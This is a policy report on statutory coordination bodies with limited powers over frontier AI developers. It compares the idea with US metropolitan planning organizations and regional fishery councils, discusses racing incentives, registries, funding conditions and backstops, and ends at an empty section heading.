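# Mandated coordination bodies with limited powers over frontier AI development

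## What a coordination body is and what powers it can be given

A mandated coordination body is an organisation that aligns the plans of parties it does not command. A statute requires it to exist or requires others to consult it. Such bodies are common but mostly obscure. Boards of local officials plan roads and bus lines for American metropolitan areas, and councils of fishers and officials draft catch limits for the seas off the US coast. In both cases several parties share something that each can damage by acting alone, and the legislature made them plan together instead of putting one authority in charge. For the companies that build the most capable AI systems, this would mean a body set up by law that brings them together or plans for them but cannot license, ban or fine them on its own authority.

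A coordination body resembles three more familiar institutions. A regulator, unlike a coordination body, can give orders and punish disobedience. An advisory committee also lacks that power, but it advises a single authority, usually a minister or agency head, and is not expected to align the plans of rival companies. A voluntary industry forum does try to align them, but its members can leave it, stop funding it or close it.

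The main voluntary forum in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its *Membership* page sets three conditions for entry: the ability to build or deploy frontier models at scale, a proven commitment to safety, and a willingness to contribute. A company with a poor safety record therefore does not qualify, though it is probably the one the other companies would most like to include. A statute can make such a company a member. The government has nevertheless begun to rely on the forum. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco (2026), in *EUA*, reported that the six companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026, agreed that December to coordinate through the forum. Two of the six, xAI and Nvidia, were not on the board listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

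### The ladder of powers

A legislature can give a coordination body very little, or nearly everything a regulator has. In rising order of formal force, the body may:

1. Convene the parties. On 3 December 2026 US officials met the six accord companies and set dates for safety checks, according to CNA (2026), in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
2. Demand information. A draft US rule, which the government later dropped, would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department a safety report every few months, as Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recount.
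3. Publish findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the science for governments and does not tell them which policy to adopt.
4. Write a plan. A metropolitan planning board sets out the roads and rail lines that its region should build over the next twenty years.
5. Review and comment on plans that others may then carry out anyway. In the 1970s local health planning agencies in the United States gave state officials an opinion on hospitals' proposals to add beds.
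6. Attach conditions to money or access. An American state loses part of its federal highway money if it lets people under 21 buy alcohol.
7. Propose rules that another body must approve. The US fishery councils draft catch limits that bind nobody until the federal government adopts them.
8. Block or license. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

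Some of these powers are of little use without the ones below them. A body that can publish findings but cannot demand information has to work from whatever companies choose to release. The literature review *International AI Institutions* records this objection to proposals for a climate-style panel on digital technology: climate scientists have rich data, while researchers studying the effects of digital technology often have no access to the data.

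In this report, a body has "limited powers" if it cannot, on its own authority, halt a company's work or punish the company. A body that proposes rules stays within this limit because someone else decides whether to adopt them. The boundary is less clear than the list suggests, and two of the listed powers can gradually come to exceed it.

A coordination body can be given the power to demand information. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national registry of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into a model, what tests they ran and what they know of its capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any standard. But commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so whoever can suspend a registration can stop deployment quickly. Hadfield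 openly describes this as an "off-switch". An agency that can suspend registrations is in effect a licensing authority. A coordination body's powers would remain limited if it kept the registry while a court or regulator decided on suspensions and fines.

The other is the power to attach conditions to access. How strongly this binds a company depends on what the access is to. A company can decline a research grant and carry on as before, but a condition on connecting to the electricity grid or selling in its largest market works much like a licence, because the company cannot easily do without either.

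### Why the indirect instruments need something behind them

A body that cannot give orders has three main ways to change what companies do. It can use convening power to call the parties to a meeting, decide who attends and require them to respond. It can use agenda-setting to decide which questions and options go to the people who make the final decision. It can also use funding conditions, which are requirements that a recipient must meet to get public money or another public benefit. All three depend on each party's outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses to take part. They also depend on a backstop, which is the regulator, law or sanction that applies if the parties do not agree or comply, and which works largely by making the outside option worse.

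The first power, convening meetings, matters when companies face consequences for staying away or staying silent. No statute obliged the accord companies to meet White House officials in December, but all six took part. The same government buys AI systems for its military, and its Federal Trade Commission had disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies at the end of September, as *Incumbent Advantage*, from the opinion blog AI Central, notes. How much this influenced the companies is a guess. A small statutory board with no agency behind it would have much less leverage when calling a meeting.

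Suppose a coordination body sets the agenda by proposing how many days' notice developers must give before they release a model, and a regulator can only accept or reject the proposal. The regulator's ideal is 30 days. If rejection means no notice at all, the regulator will accept anything short of 60 days, because even 59 is closer to its ideal than zero. If an older law already guarantees 20 days, the regulator will accept nothing above 40. The body's agenda-setting power therefore depends on how bad the fallback is for the regulator, and the body loses that power if the regulator can rewrite the proposal.

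A company offered funding with conditions weighs the benefit against the burden of the terms, and rich companies have good alternatives. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" over its demand for safeguards, and that lawsuits had followed. Meanwhile, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and others signed agreements that let the Pentagon use their models in classified systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that by November a new Anthropic model was at the top of a leading capability index, and that the model's named users included the trading firms Jump and Balyasny. Anthropic had stayed at the frontier despite the displeasure of one very large customer. In this dispute the company wanted the safeguards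 and the government objected, so a funder's conditions may serve purposes other than safety.

### The frontier developers and the problem they share

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability, though each law sets its own threshold. At the end of 2026, four American companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their ranking changes by month and by measure. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models in the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which combines many tests. The best model scored 58 points and Google's best scored 50. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon soon afterwards, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook it with 65. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the last week of November, Google held the first three places in the general ranking on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers,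 and Meta's best model effectively tied for third.

A fifth American company, Elon Musk's xAI (called SpaceX or SpaceXAI in recent reports), is a little behind. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it fourth among laboratories in early September, after Meta. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October, the best open-weight model scored 12 points below the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index. Nvidia signed the White House accord but is mainly a chip company.

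How a threshold is worded therefore determines who has to take part, and drafters have got it wrong before. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. They would leave the definition to an agency that can update it.

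Coordination is meant to solve an incentive problem. Each developer fears that if it alone slows down, or moves computing power from capability research to safety, a rival will take its customers and its lead. By the count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), the four largest American developers released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. One rule for all three would lengthen this to 69 months. If a single laboratory adopts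 the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. These figures rest on assumed inputs, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

Developers may also need to coordinate after something goes wrong. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect joint response, because everyone benefits from preparation but only those who pay for it bear the cost. Mengesha proposes, among other measures, standing venues where organisations share plans in advance for which signals would lead to which actions and who would decide. This wouldn't require anyone to slow development, and the power to convene organisations might be nearly enough to make it happen.

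### The case for a weak body, and the case against

A legislature that worries about frontier AI might choose weak powers partly because the science is unsettled. Hadfield notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton consider AI an existential risk, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks the concern is ridiculous. Rules written too early can also miss their target and be hard to remove. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping shortly before the personal computer made most of it irrelevant. They want governments to gather information and build expertise now, and to regulate if the need becomes clear.

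There are also legal, political and practical reasons to limit the body's powers. Winter and Bullock concede that in the United States, giving an agency unsupervised control over questions of immense economic and political significance can raise constitutional problems. A body that only collects information, plans and comments should be less exposed to that challenge. Companies also resist light duties less. When the Commerce Department consulted on its reporting rule, the AI companies did not object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. Hiring experts and learning to handle secret information safely takes years, so a modest body that starts now may be more useful in a crisis than a powerful one that is still recruiting.

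Game theory gives this position limited support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster would end the profits of both. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, fear of disaster restrains them without any government. In between, either racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In that middle range, a body with no power to punish could plausibly make a difference by giving each firm grounds to expect restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain in the model when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time, which suggests that the power to demand information is more valuable than its low place on the ladder implies. But the model has only two firms, and both know how large the danger is, while in reality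 there are more developers and they disagree about it.

The opposing view is that a weak body delays real regulation by taking the place of a regulator. AI Central makes a version of this argument about the White House accord. The accord's signatories called for binding federal oversight in September, then signed a one-page voluntary text that was weaker than what they had called for and carried no penalties. The blog argues that the companies have drafted their own future rules in a form that suits large incumbents, because the text says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives some reason to worry about rules that companies write for themselves. It finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "have weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds,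 genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Both sources, however, are about voluntary measures, and a statutory body could demand things that a voluntary one cannot. Nor does either show that a stronger law would have passed otherwise, which the charge of delay requires and which is very hard to establish. The objection is strongest against the assumption in *Radical Optionality* that governments will act once they have the evidence. They may not, particularly if companies can point to an existing body as proof that someone is handling the matter. Winter and Bullock themselves suggest a partial remedy, if-then rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. A founding statute could provide that a particular event, such as a failed safety test or a refusal to hand over information, brings in a regulator with power to act. The coordination body would then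 have a backstop from the start, and the legislature would not need to find a second majority during an emergency.

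## Metropolitan planning organizations in the United States

The United States has mandated coordination in road planning since 1962. The main body is now the metropolitan planning organization (MPO), a board of mostly local politicians that plans the roads, bus lines and railways of one urban area. An MPO cannot order a mayor or a state engineer to build anything. But nearly everyone who builds roads in America wants federal money, and a transport project in an MPO's area can get it only if the project has come through the MPO's planning process.

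Griffith's *Evolution of Metropolitan Planning Organizations (MPOs) into Multi-Functional Regional Roles* (2021) recounts that a 1962 act of Congress made federal road aid in urban areas of more than 50,000 people depend on joint planning by state and local governments. The road builders' trade association wanted cooperation to stay voluntary. Robert Moses, who ran New York's bridge and tunnel authority, told Congress that tying highway approvals to a comprehensive plan would bring the federal programme in his city to "a complete standstill", because such plans would take more than ten years to finish. But the federal government was paying 90 percent of the cost of interstate highways, and urban transport planning spread quickly. Many areas still had no body able to do it well, so in 1973 Congress required each urban area to have an MPO and set aside half of one percent of federal road aid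 to pay for the planning.

### From plan to money

The rules are now in section 134 of title 23 of the U.S. Code. Every urban area with more than 50,000 people must have an MPO. It is designated by agreement between the governor and local governments that together represent at least 75 percent of the people affected, including the largest city, or through a procedure in state law. There were 381 MPOs in 2009, according to *Metropolitan Planning Organizations* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

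In areas of more than 200,000 people, the statute requires the MPO's board to consist of local elected officials, state officials, and officials from the agencies that run major forms of transport, including public transport. The MPO's bylaws or state law determine how many seats and votes each group gets.

The board must produce two main documents. One is a long-range plan that looks at least 20 years ahead, forecasts how people and goods will travel, and shows where the money will come from. The other is a list of projects planned for the region over roughly the next four years. The list gives each project's cost, its funding sources and the body that will build it, and every project must fit the long-range plan.

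The total cost of the projects on the list also cannot exceed the money that the region can reasonably expect to receive. Much of the MPO's influence comes from this limit, because including one project can mean leaving another off. Griffith reports that in the 1980s many MPOs simply compiled wish lists, and state and local officials then decided which projects went ahead. In 1991 Congress required the lists to match available funds, doubled the money for running MPOs, and let the large ones allocate some federal transport funds themselves.

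The list then goes to the state. If the state approves it, the state must include it unchanged in a statewide programme, which the federal highway and public transport agencies approve at least once every four years. If the state refuses, none of the listed projects can receive federal money. But the state also needs the region's cooperation, because its own federally funded highways in the area must be on the list. GAO observes that this arrangement compels the two sides to coordinate.

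Congress had not changed any of this by early December 2026. It had extended the current transport law, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, from its autumn expiry date to 11 December, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) reported that another extension was likely. A House committee had advanced a replacement, the BUILD America 250 Act, in May, but the full House had not voted on it. According to *BUILD America 250 Act Memo* (2026), written by CSAC, the association of California's counties, for its members, the bill would let MPOs spend planning money on more things, such as preliminary design, and let those with enough legal, technical and financial capacity receive some of that money directly. This would make MPOs slightly less dependent on the states, but their boards still could not order anyone to build a road.

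The extension cut funding for public transport by 20 percent and for passenger rail by 83 percent but left highway programmes untouched, according to Streetsblog USA's *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (2026). A place on the list makes a project eligible for federal money but doesn't guarantee that the money arrives. In the same article, Beth Osborne of Transportation for America, an advocacy group, complained that the administration had been freezing and rescinding money for projects it disliked, and that the communities affected could seldom afford to sue.

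### One road through the process

Suppose Elmford, an imaginary suburb in a metropolitan area of 600,000 people, wants to widen a congested road to its business park. The work would cost $50 million, and Elmford hopes the federal government will pay $40 million. The town's engineer sends the proposal to the MPO.

The board first decides whether to include the road widening in the long-range plan. Its staff run a traffic model and report that the widening would shorten journeys for some years. If the board leaves it out anyway, Elmford cannot get federal money for it until the board amends the plan or renews it, which it must do every four or five years.

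The road now has to compete for a place on the four-year list. The region expects $300 million over the four years, and the board has already committed $270 million to other projects. Elmford's road would need the remaining $30 million and another $20 million taken from projects that other towns are counting on. The central city wants $25 million for a bus corridor. The board votes for the bus corridor and spends the last $5 million on design work for Elmford's road, whose construction must wait for a later list.

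Elmford can generally still widen its road if it finds $50 million of its own. But few suburbs have that much to spare, so the vote probably delays the road by several years.

The state transport department can still reopen the matter, and it may prefer the road, which feeds one of its highways. It can refuse to approve the list, though this would also delay the state's own projects in the region. It could more quietly hint that its contribution to the bus corridor depends on an earlier date for the road. The board can likewise threaten to leave a state highway off the next list. They will probably bargain, and the final list may put the road a year or two earlier than the board wanted.

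Once the list is approved, an MPO in an area of this size also chooses which listed projects go first, in consultation with the state and the public transport operators. When GAO described the system in 2009, MPOs did not make this choice for projects on the national highway system or under the federal bridge and interstate maintenance programmes. The city, the state or the bus operator then builds each project.

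While Elmford waits, it rezones the farmland beside the road for 2,000 houses, which the MPO's board cannot stop. The MPO's traffic forecast is now wrong, and Elmford will have a much stronger case for widening the road when the board draws up its next list.

### What the board cannot do

GAO sent questionnaires to all 381 MPOs in early 2009 and received 328 replies. It also studied eight metropolitan areas in four states, including San Francisco and Sherman, Texas. About 80 percent of the MPOs that replied called their lack of authority to carry out their own plans at least a moderate challenge. Thirty-seven percent said they implemented projects, and 16 percent had some part in running public transport. Most rely on cities, counties and the state to do what their plans propose.

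Land use is probably the most serious gap, because the location of houses and offices determines much of the traffic. About 70 percent of MPOs told GAO that they did some land-use planning, but the decisions generally belong to local governments. In one region that GAO visited, local governments were often reluctant to follow the regional plan when deciding what to build where because, an official there said, they found it hard to put the region ahead of their own community.

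Most MPOs also have little money of their own. Some receive a local tax or part of public transport fares, but about 80 percent get most of their planning budget from the federal government. State transport departments receive this money and distribute it among the MPOs by formula. State and local governments must add at least 20 percent, and two-thirds of the MPOs had trouble securing this share. One could not raise the matching money, so it could not use all of its federal allocation or hire the staff it needed. The median MPO had four full-time employees.

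The state has power over MPOs beyond distributing planning money. An MPO has to fit its project list to a budget, but one official told GAO that his organisation had to submit its list without knowing how much money the state had available. The state also builds many of the projects. The Congressional Research Service's 2010 report to Congress, *Metropolitan Transportation Planning*, concluded that MPOs had generally remained subordinate to state transportation departments in choosing projects, even after several laws meant to strengthen them, and were arguably subordinate to local governments as well.

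The effect of this planning on which roads and railways get built is hard to establish. GAO concluded that after more than 30 years of mandatory planning there was still too little information to tell whether the process was addressing the country's main transport problems. Federal reviewers checked whether MPOs had followed the procedures, but did not look at results such as congestion or safety. MPOs reported that available money and public support influenced investment more than their own analysis did.

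GAO's survey answers call for some caution, because an organisation that says it lacks power and money is also asking for them. There is a hint of this in the results, as 79 percent of MPOs said more authority to implement projects would make planning more effective, but over half said they lacked the capacity to use it.

### Whose votes shape the list

If a place on the list is valuable, it should matter who votes on it. Nelson, Sanchez and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Metropolitan Planning Organization Voting Structure and Transit Investment Bias* by comparing how MPOs allot votes with how their regions invest. They found that, with other factors held constant, investment shifted by 1 to 9 percent away from public transport and other modes and towards highways for each suburban voting member.

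As Nelson and colleagues word it, the shift of 1 to 9 percent is in the mix of investment, though people sometimes report it as a fall in transit spending. If transit received 30 percent of a region's investment and lost 9 percentage points to highways, its budget would fall by almost a third.

There are also good reasons not to rely on the number, including its very wide range. Regions with many suburban board members probably have many suburban residents who drive, so they might choose highways under any voting rule. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but seldom remove it. The effect also cannot be the same for every extra member, since ten new members at 9 percent each would leave almost nothing for public transport. Nelson and colleagues called for more research on whether the bias exists and how large it is.

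Other work shows that the boards are unrepresentative, which is easier to demonstrate than an effect on spending. Sanchez (2006) points out in *An Inherent Bias?* that voters generally do not elect people to serve on an MPO and that no law requires votes in proportion to population. A federal survey of 279 MPOs, summarised by Griffith, found weighted voting on only 13 percent of boards. Where each town has one vote, a suburb of 20,000 people has as much say as a central city of half a million. Boston's board partly offsets this by giving the city a permanent seat with two votes, but it also includes 12 other municipalities. Renters, who are more likely than homeowners to depend on public transport, are also underrepresented. According to a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing, research by Yonah Freemark and Lydia Lo of the Urban Institute found that 97 percent of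 board members own their homes, compared with 69 percent of households in the median metropolitan area.

In 2012, Congress tried to correct part of the imbalance by requiring the boards of large MPOs to include representatives of public transport providers. *A seat at the table?*, the first full inventory of these seats, found that the providers had somewhat more votes than earlier estimates suggested and that federal policy had modestly increased their formal role. A count of seats cannot show whether the extra votes changed how MPOs allocated funds.

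Votes are also only one source of influence. State transport departments held 6.4 percent of the seats in the federal survey, yet many MPOs complain that the state dominates the process. States have this influence because they control money and build projects. A legislature designing a coordination body could therefore balance the seats carefully and still leave most of the power with whoever pays for the work.

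### The Atlanta freeze

Federal law adds another condition in areas that violate air-quality standards or have only recently met them. The MPO must forecast the traffic its plan would produce and enter the volumes and speeds into an Environmental Protection Agency model that estimates emissions. Total emissions must stay within a limit in the state's air-quality plan. If the MPO cannot show that they will, all projects except certain exempt kinds must wait. About half of the MPOs in GAO's survey contained an area under this rule.

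The approval of Atlanta's transport plan lapsed in January 1998 because the region's ozone levels exceeded the federal standard and its planners could not produce a new plan whose forecast emissions stayed under the limit. The region could then no longer commit federal money to new roads that would add capacity, though maintenance and safety work could continue. Road projects approved before the lapse could also proceed until March 1999, when a federal appeals court struck down the rule that allowed them. That year, Georgia's legislature created a regional transport authority with a say over the region's transport plans and over road access to large developments. The restrictions ended in 2000, after the region produced a plan that kept forecast emissions under the limit.

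Georgia could still spend its federal money during the freeze, but only on exempt projects or in other parts of the state. This did little to satisfy politicians and road builders in the fast-growing Atlanta region, and the state accepted a new authority. The freeze was probably not the only reason, since congestion there was already a political issue.

Every four years, the federal transport agencies review whether to certify each metropolitan planning organization (MPO) that serves more than 200,000 people, and they can withhold highway and transit funds if it has broken the planning rules. In 2009, the officials in charge could not recall any MPO being refused certification in the previous ten years. One of them told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that a finding of noncompliance would be as much the Department of Transportation's failure as the MPO's. The MPOs mostly regarded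 the reviews as a formality and valued informal advice more.

The difference probably arises because officials must choose to refuse certification, and doing so punishes people they work with every month. Under the air-quality rule, funding stops by default when projected emissions exceed the limit, and resumes only when someone acts. A legislature that wants a credible sanction has reason to prefer the automatic cutoff.

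But an automatic rule is reliable only if the measurement that triggers it is reliable, and here the MPO does the forecasting or hires someone to do it. The federal government set no minimum standard for travel models. Most MPOs with a model used a type that, according to GAO, cannot properly estimate how small transport projects affect emissions. A region under pressure to pass therefore has some freedom to choose assumptions that help it pass. Atlanta's failure suggests that this freedom is limited, though other regions may have passed when they should not have.

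### Would stronger powers help?

Griffith wants Congress and the states to make MPOs much stronger. She notes that Congress has added to their duties over the years, so they must now consider the environment, economic growth, storm water and the resilience of the transport system as well as traffic. Since 2012, partly in response to GAO's criticism, they have also had to set targets for results such as road safety and congestion. Griffith reads this as an implied duty to achieve those results. She doubts that a body can fairly be held responsible for outcomes when others decide what to build and where people will live. She therefore proposes giving MPOs the power to carry out their plans, an independent source of revenue, some power over land use, and boards whose votes reflect population.

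Griffith has two working models: the elected metropolitan government of Portland, Oregon, and the council for the Twin Cities of Minnesota, whose members the governor appoints. Both serve as their area's MPO and have wide powers to plan land use and provide services such as waste disposal. They show that a strong regional body can survive for decades. But Griffith acknowledges that no other state has copied them, and she thinks political coalitions are unlikely to support fully integrating land use and transport planning. As a fallback, she proposes a power to review local zoning and plans for compliance with regional goals.

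One objection to strengthening MPOs is that local governments would leave or obstruct them. This is mostly a prediction, since few MPOs have ever had enough power to provoke that response. The threat to leave seems weak under present rules, because a single town cannot opt out of the planning area and keep its access to federal transport money, which comes only through the MPO's process. A large city has more leverage, because a region needs its consent to designate an MPO by agreement.

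Local governments can obstruct a plan much more easily than they can leave the MPO, because they decide on zoning, own many of the roads and supply part of the matching money. They could also press their state legislature to reverse any transfer of power. The Congressional Research Service records the opposite view to Griffith's, that Congress should abolish MPOs or at least significantly curtail their functions.

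An MPO official whom GAO interviewed thought that new powers might make planning harder, because an MPO can broker agreements partly by having no stake in building or operating what it plans. If it ran a railway, towns that wanted roads would have reason to doubt its neutrality. Some MPOs inside city governments already report that other towns see them as less impartial. But one large MPO with good relationships across its region told GAO that it still needed authority over land use to deal with its most important problems. Eight case studies are too few to show which experience is typical.

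San Francisco's MPO has avoided part of the dilemma by making funding for some local projects depend on whether the town adopts "smart growth" policies, which generally call for denser building near public transport. The MPO cannot zone land, but it can make zoning decisions more or less expensive for towns. This approach requires less from the legislature than Griffith's reforms do, but it works only where towns want the money.

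The federal funding condition has held for so long mainly because recipients wanted money that few cities or states could replace, and a metropolitan area cannot move its roads to a country with easier rules. Compliance also cost them little, since federal funds paid for most of the planning. The condition has less force where there is less money. An official at one small MPO estimated that the region received about a tenth of what its necessary projects would cost, so a place on the MPO's project list must often have meant little. MPOs have found the state transport department hardest to influence, and it also has the best outside option, since it can spend much of its money in other parts of the state. Funding conditions may likewise have less force over AI developers, which have a great deal of money and can move some of their work.

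## Regional fishery councils

The eight regional fishery management councils owe most of their influence to drafting fishing rules, whereas metropolitan planning organizations owe most of theirs to federal money. Congress created the councils in 1976, in what is now the Magnuson-Stevens Act, to plan fishing in federal waters, which generally extend from 3 to 200 nautical miles offshore. A council writes the plan for a fishery and the regulations that carry it out, and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether they become law. In practice, the National Marine Fisheries Service, an agency in the Commerce Department, decides on the Secretary's behalf.

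### Who sits on a council

Under the U.S. Code's *Regional Fishery Management Councils*, each council has between 7 and 21 voting members. The Gulf of Mexico council has 17. Five are the chief fisheries officials of the Gulf states, and one is the regional director of the federal fisheries service. The Secretary appoints the other 11 to three-year terms from lists that the governors draw up. A governor must first consult the state's commercial and recreational fishing interests and then offer at least three names for each vacancy. The Secretary can remove an appointee only if two-thirds of the council recommends it or if the appointee has broken the rules on financial interests.

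The eight councils have 72 appointed seats, and the Secretary fills about a third of them each year, according to NOAA Fisheries. Some appointees come from environmental groups and universities. But the statute directs the Secretary to balance the seats between people active in commercial fishing and those active in recreational fishing, and contains no similar instruction for conservationists or people who eat fish.

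### From a draft to a rule

A council drafts its plan in public. It holds hearings, takes advice from a committee of scientists and a committee of fishing businesses, and adopts the plan by majority vote. The service publishes the plan for 60 days of comment and then has 30 days to approve it, reject it or approve part of it. If the service does not act in that time, the plan takes effect under the U.S. Code's *Action by Secretary*.

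This automatic approval has limited effect, because a plan binds nobody until the service issues regulations, and regulations never take effect unless the service acts. The service checks that the council's draft regulations fit the plan and the law, takes comments for 15 to 60 days, and issues a final version. It can change the council's text, but it must consult the council first and publish an explanation of the changes.

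If the service rejects a plan, it must tell the council which law the plan conflicts with and how to fix the conflict. The council can then submit a revised version. Generally, the service can write a plan itself only if the council takes unreasonably long or fails to revise a rejected one. But once the service declares a stock overfished, meaning that too few fish are left, the council has two years to act. If it doesn't, the service must write a plan within nine months.

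Catch limits for gag grouper, a reef fish, went through this process between 2022 and 2024, according to the federal appeals court decision in *Russo v. Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (11th Cir. 2026). In 2022 the service told the Gulf council that fishers were taking too many gag. At the council's request, the service imposed temporary limits while the council worked on a lasting plan. The council then voted 14 to 1 for a plan that cut the annual catch limits by about 86 percent. The service approved the plan in early 2024 and issued the council's regulations unchanged.

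### What the drafter gains

The Gulf council's plan was formally only a recommendation, but it reached the service as a finished text backed by public hearings, scientific advice and a nearly unanimous vote. To reject it, the service would have had to give its reasons, send the plan back and wait while the two-year deadline approached. An official who would have preferred a slightly different rule therefore had little reason to reject the plan.

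A drafter gains most when the approver can only accept or reject the draft, as in the earlier example of notice periods for AI releases. The fisheries service can also rewrite draft regulations, so a council cannot move the rules as far from what the service wants. A council can still get its way on choices the service cares little about, some of which matter a great deal to fishers. The Fifth Circuit's *Arnesen v. Lutnick* (2026) concerns a Gulf council draft that cut the limit for greater amberjack by about 80 percent for commercial boats and 74 percent for recreational ones. The law required the council to end overfishing and divide the burden fairly, but the council had some freedom to decide what was fair. The service issued this draft unaltered too.

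The service can influence a council's draft before the council formally submits it, so an unaltered submission doesn't prove that the council got its way. In February 2023, New England's council sent the service a preliminary package that included catch limits for 16 stocks and a new rebuilding plan for Gulf of Maine cod. According to the First Circuit's *New England Fishermen's Stewardship Association v. Lutnick* (2026), the service replied in April with a letter of concerns. Thirteen days later the council submitted a version with all the requested changes. The service had obtained them without using its formal power to alter the draft, and it proposed every measure as the council had recommended it. The regional director of the service, who also has a vote on the council, had urged the service to publish the proposal.

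Drafting therefore gives a council real influence, but mostly over choices the service is willing to accept. The service can also write the rules itself if a council refuses to act.

### The scientists' ceiling

Congress limited the councils' discretion in a 2006 act that requires them to set an annual catch limit for each fishery they manage. The limit cannot exceed the level that a council's scientific committee or a peer-review process recommends. If the scientists recommend at most 10,000 tonnes, the council may choose 8,000 but not 11,000. It can still decide who catches the fish, when, and with what gear. The requirement applied from 2010 to stocks that fishers were catching too fast and from 2011 to nearly all others.

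Under the old rules, fishers who stood to lose income could press their council to set a catch limit higher than its scientists recommended. Now they first have to get the scientists to change their recommendation. This protection is incomplete, because the council appoints the committee of scientists that makes the recommendation. Committee members must be government employees, academics or independent experts with strong credentials, and they must disclose their financial interests in fishing. But the rule that bars appointed council members from voting when they have a conflict of interest does not apply to committee members.

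The fisheries service's annual reports to Congress show an improvement since then. In 2007, fishers were catching 41 stocks too fast, or 17 percent of those whose status the service knew. By 2023 that had fallen to 21 stocks, or about 6 percent. Populations have recovered less. The share of overfished stocks fell from 24 to 18 percent, but their number hardly changed, from 45 in 2007 to 47 in 2023.

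These figures don't isolate the effect of the ceiling. The service knew the status of many more stocks in 2023, so the percentages cover different sets of stocks. Congress had already strengthened the rules on rebuilding stocks in 1996, and some of the improvement might have happened without the ceiling. Almost every federal fishery came under the ceiling at about the same time, so there is also no good comparison group. Still, the ceiling should affect the rate of catch first, and the rate of catch improved most. A population can stay small for years after the rate of catch falls if the species breeds slowly or the water warms.

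For the ceiling to work, the estimates must also be good and fishers must stay within the limit. Greater amberjack had reportedly been overfished since 2003 and was under a rebuilding plan, yet a 2020 assessment found that it was still overfished.

A similar ceiling would be harder to write for AI. Fisheries scientists can give their advice in tonnes even when they disagree about the size of a stock. A committee advising AI developers would have to say how capable a model can safely be with a given set of safeguards, but neither capability nor safeguards have an agreed unit of measurement. The committee could more easily set a narrower condition, such as a test that a model must pass before release.

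### Fishers as rule-makers

Council members who own fishing boats vote on how much those boats may catch. A criminal statute forbids most federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but the U.S. Code exempts appointed council members from that statute if they publicly disclose their interests in fishing, including those of a spouse or employer.

Members must still abstain if a decision would bring them a "substantially disproportionate benefit" compared with others who fish in the same sector or with the same type of gear. A trawler owner can therefore vote for a rule that helps all trawlers at the expense of boats that fish with hooks. Members who have to abstain can join the debate and state for the record how they would have voted. If the council acts before the Secretary has reviewed a disputed abstention, the Secretary's ruling cannot undo the council's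 decision.

The Gulf cases suggest that fishers on a council do not always vote for larger catches. Ten of the 11 members whom the Secretary had appointed to the Gulf council voted for the deep cut in amberjack. By then, however, the service had demanded action and the scientists' ceiling limited what the council could propose, so the vote is weak evidence of what the members would have done without these constraints. The amberjack's failure to recover by 2020 is more worrying. Members may have been reluctant to hurt their own sector, but poor estimates or unexpectedly large catches could have had the same result. Self-interest is more likely to affect how a council divides a catch between sectors, where the abstention rule mostly allows members to vote in their own interest.

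The case for industry seats is that fishers know things officials do not, such as where the fish have moved and which rules a skipper can easily evade. They may also be more willing to obey rules that other fishers helped write. Congress shared at least part of this view, since one stated purpose of the act is to let states, the fishing industry, consumer groups and environmental organisations take part in making plans. The Fifth Circuit called the arrangement a "highly successful" form of cooperation between levels of government, but it was deciding a constitutional question and did not test that claim against data on fish.

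Two fishing-industry groups urged the same court to preserve the system, warning that businesses like their members' would face great uncertainty without it. Their support is some evidence of consent, but businesses that do well under the existing rules have the most reason to defend them, and the people suing were also fishers.

The abstention rule would not transfer well to frontier AI. It compares a member with many others in the same sector, but there are only about four American frontier developers, so almost any serious decision would affect one of them far more than the rest. Developers could seldom vote under a strict rule, and a loose one would let them vote for their own advantage. It would probably be better to let them supply information and argue over drafts while others vote.

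### The constitutional limit on vetoes

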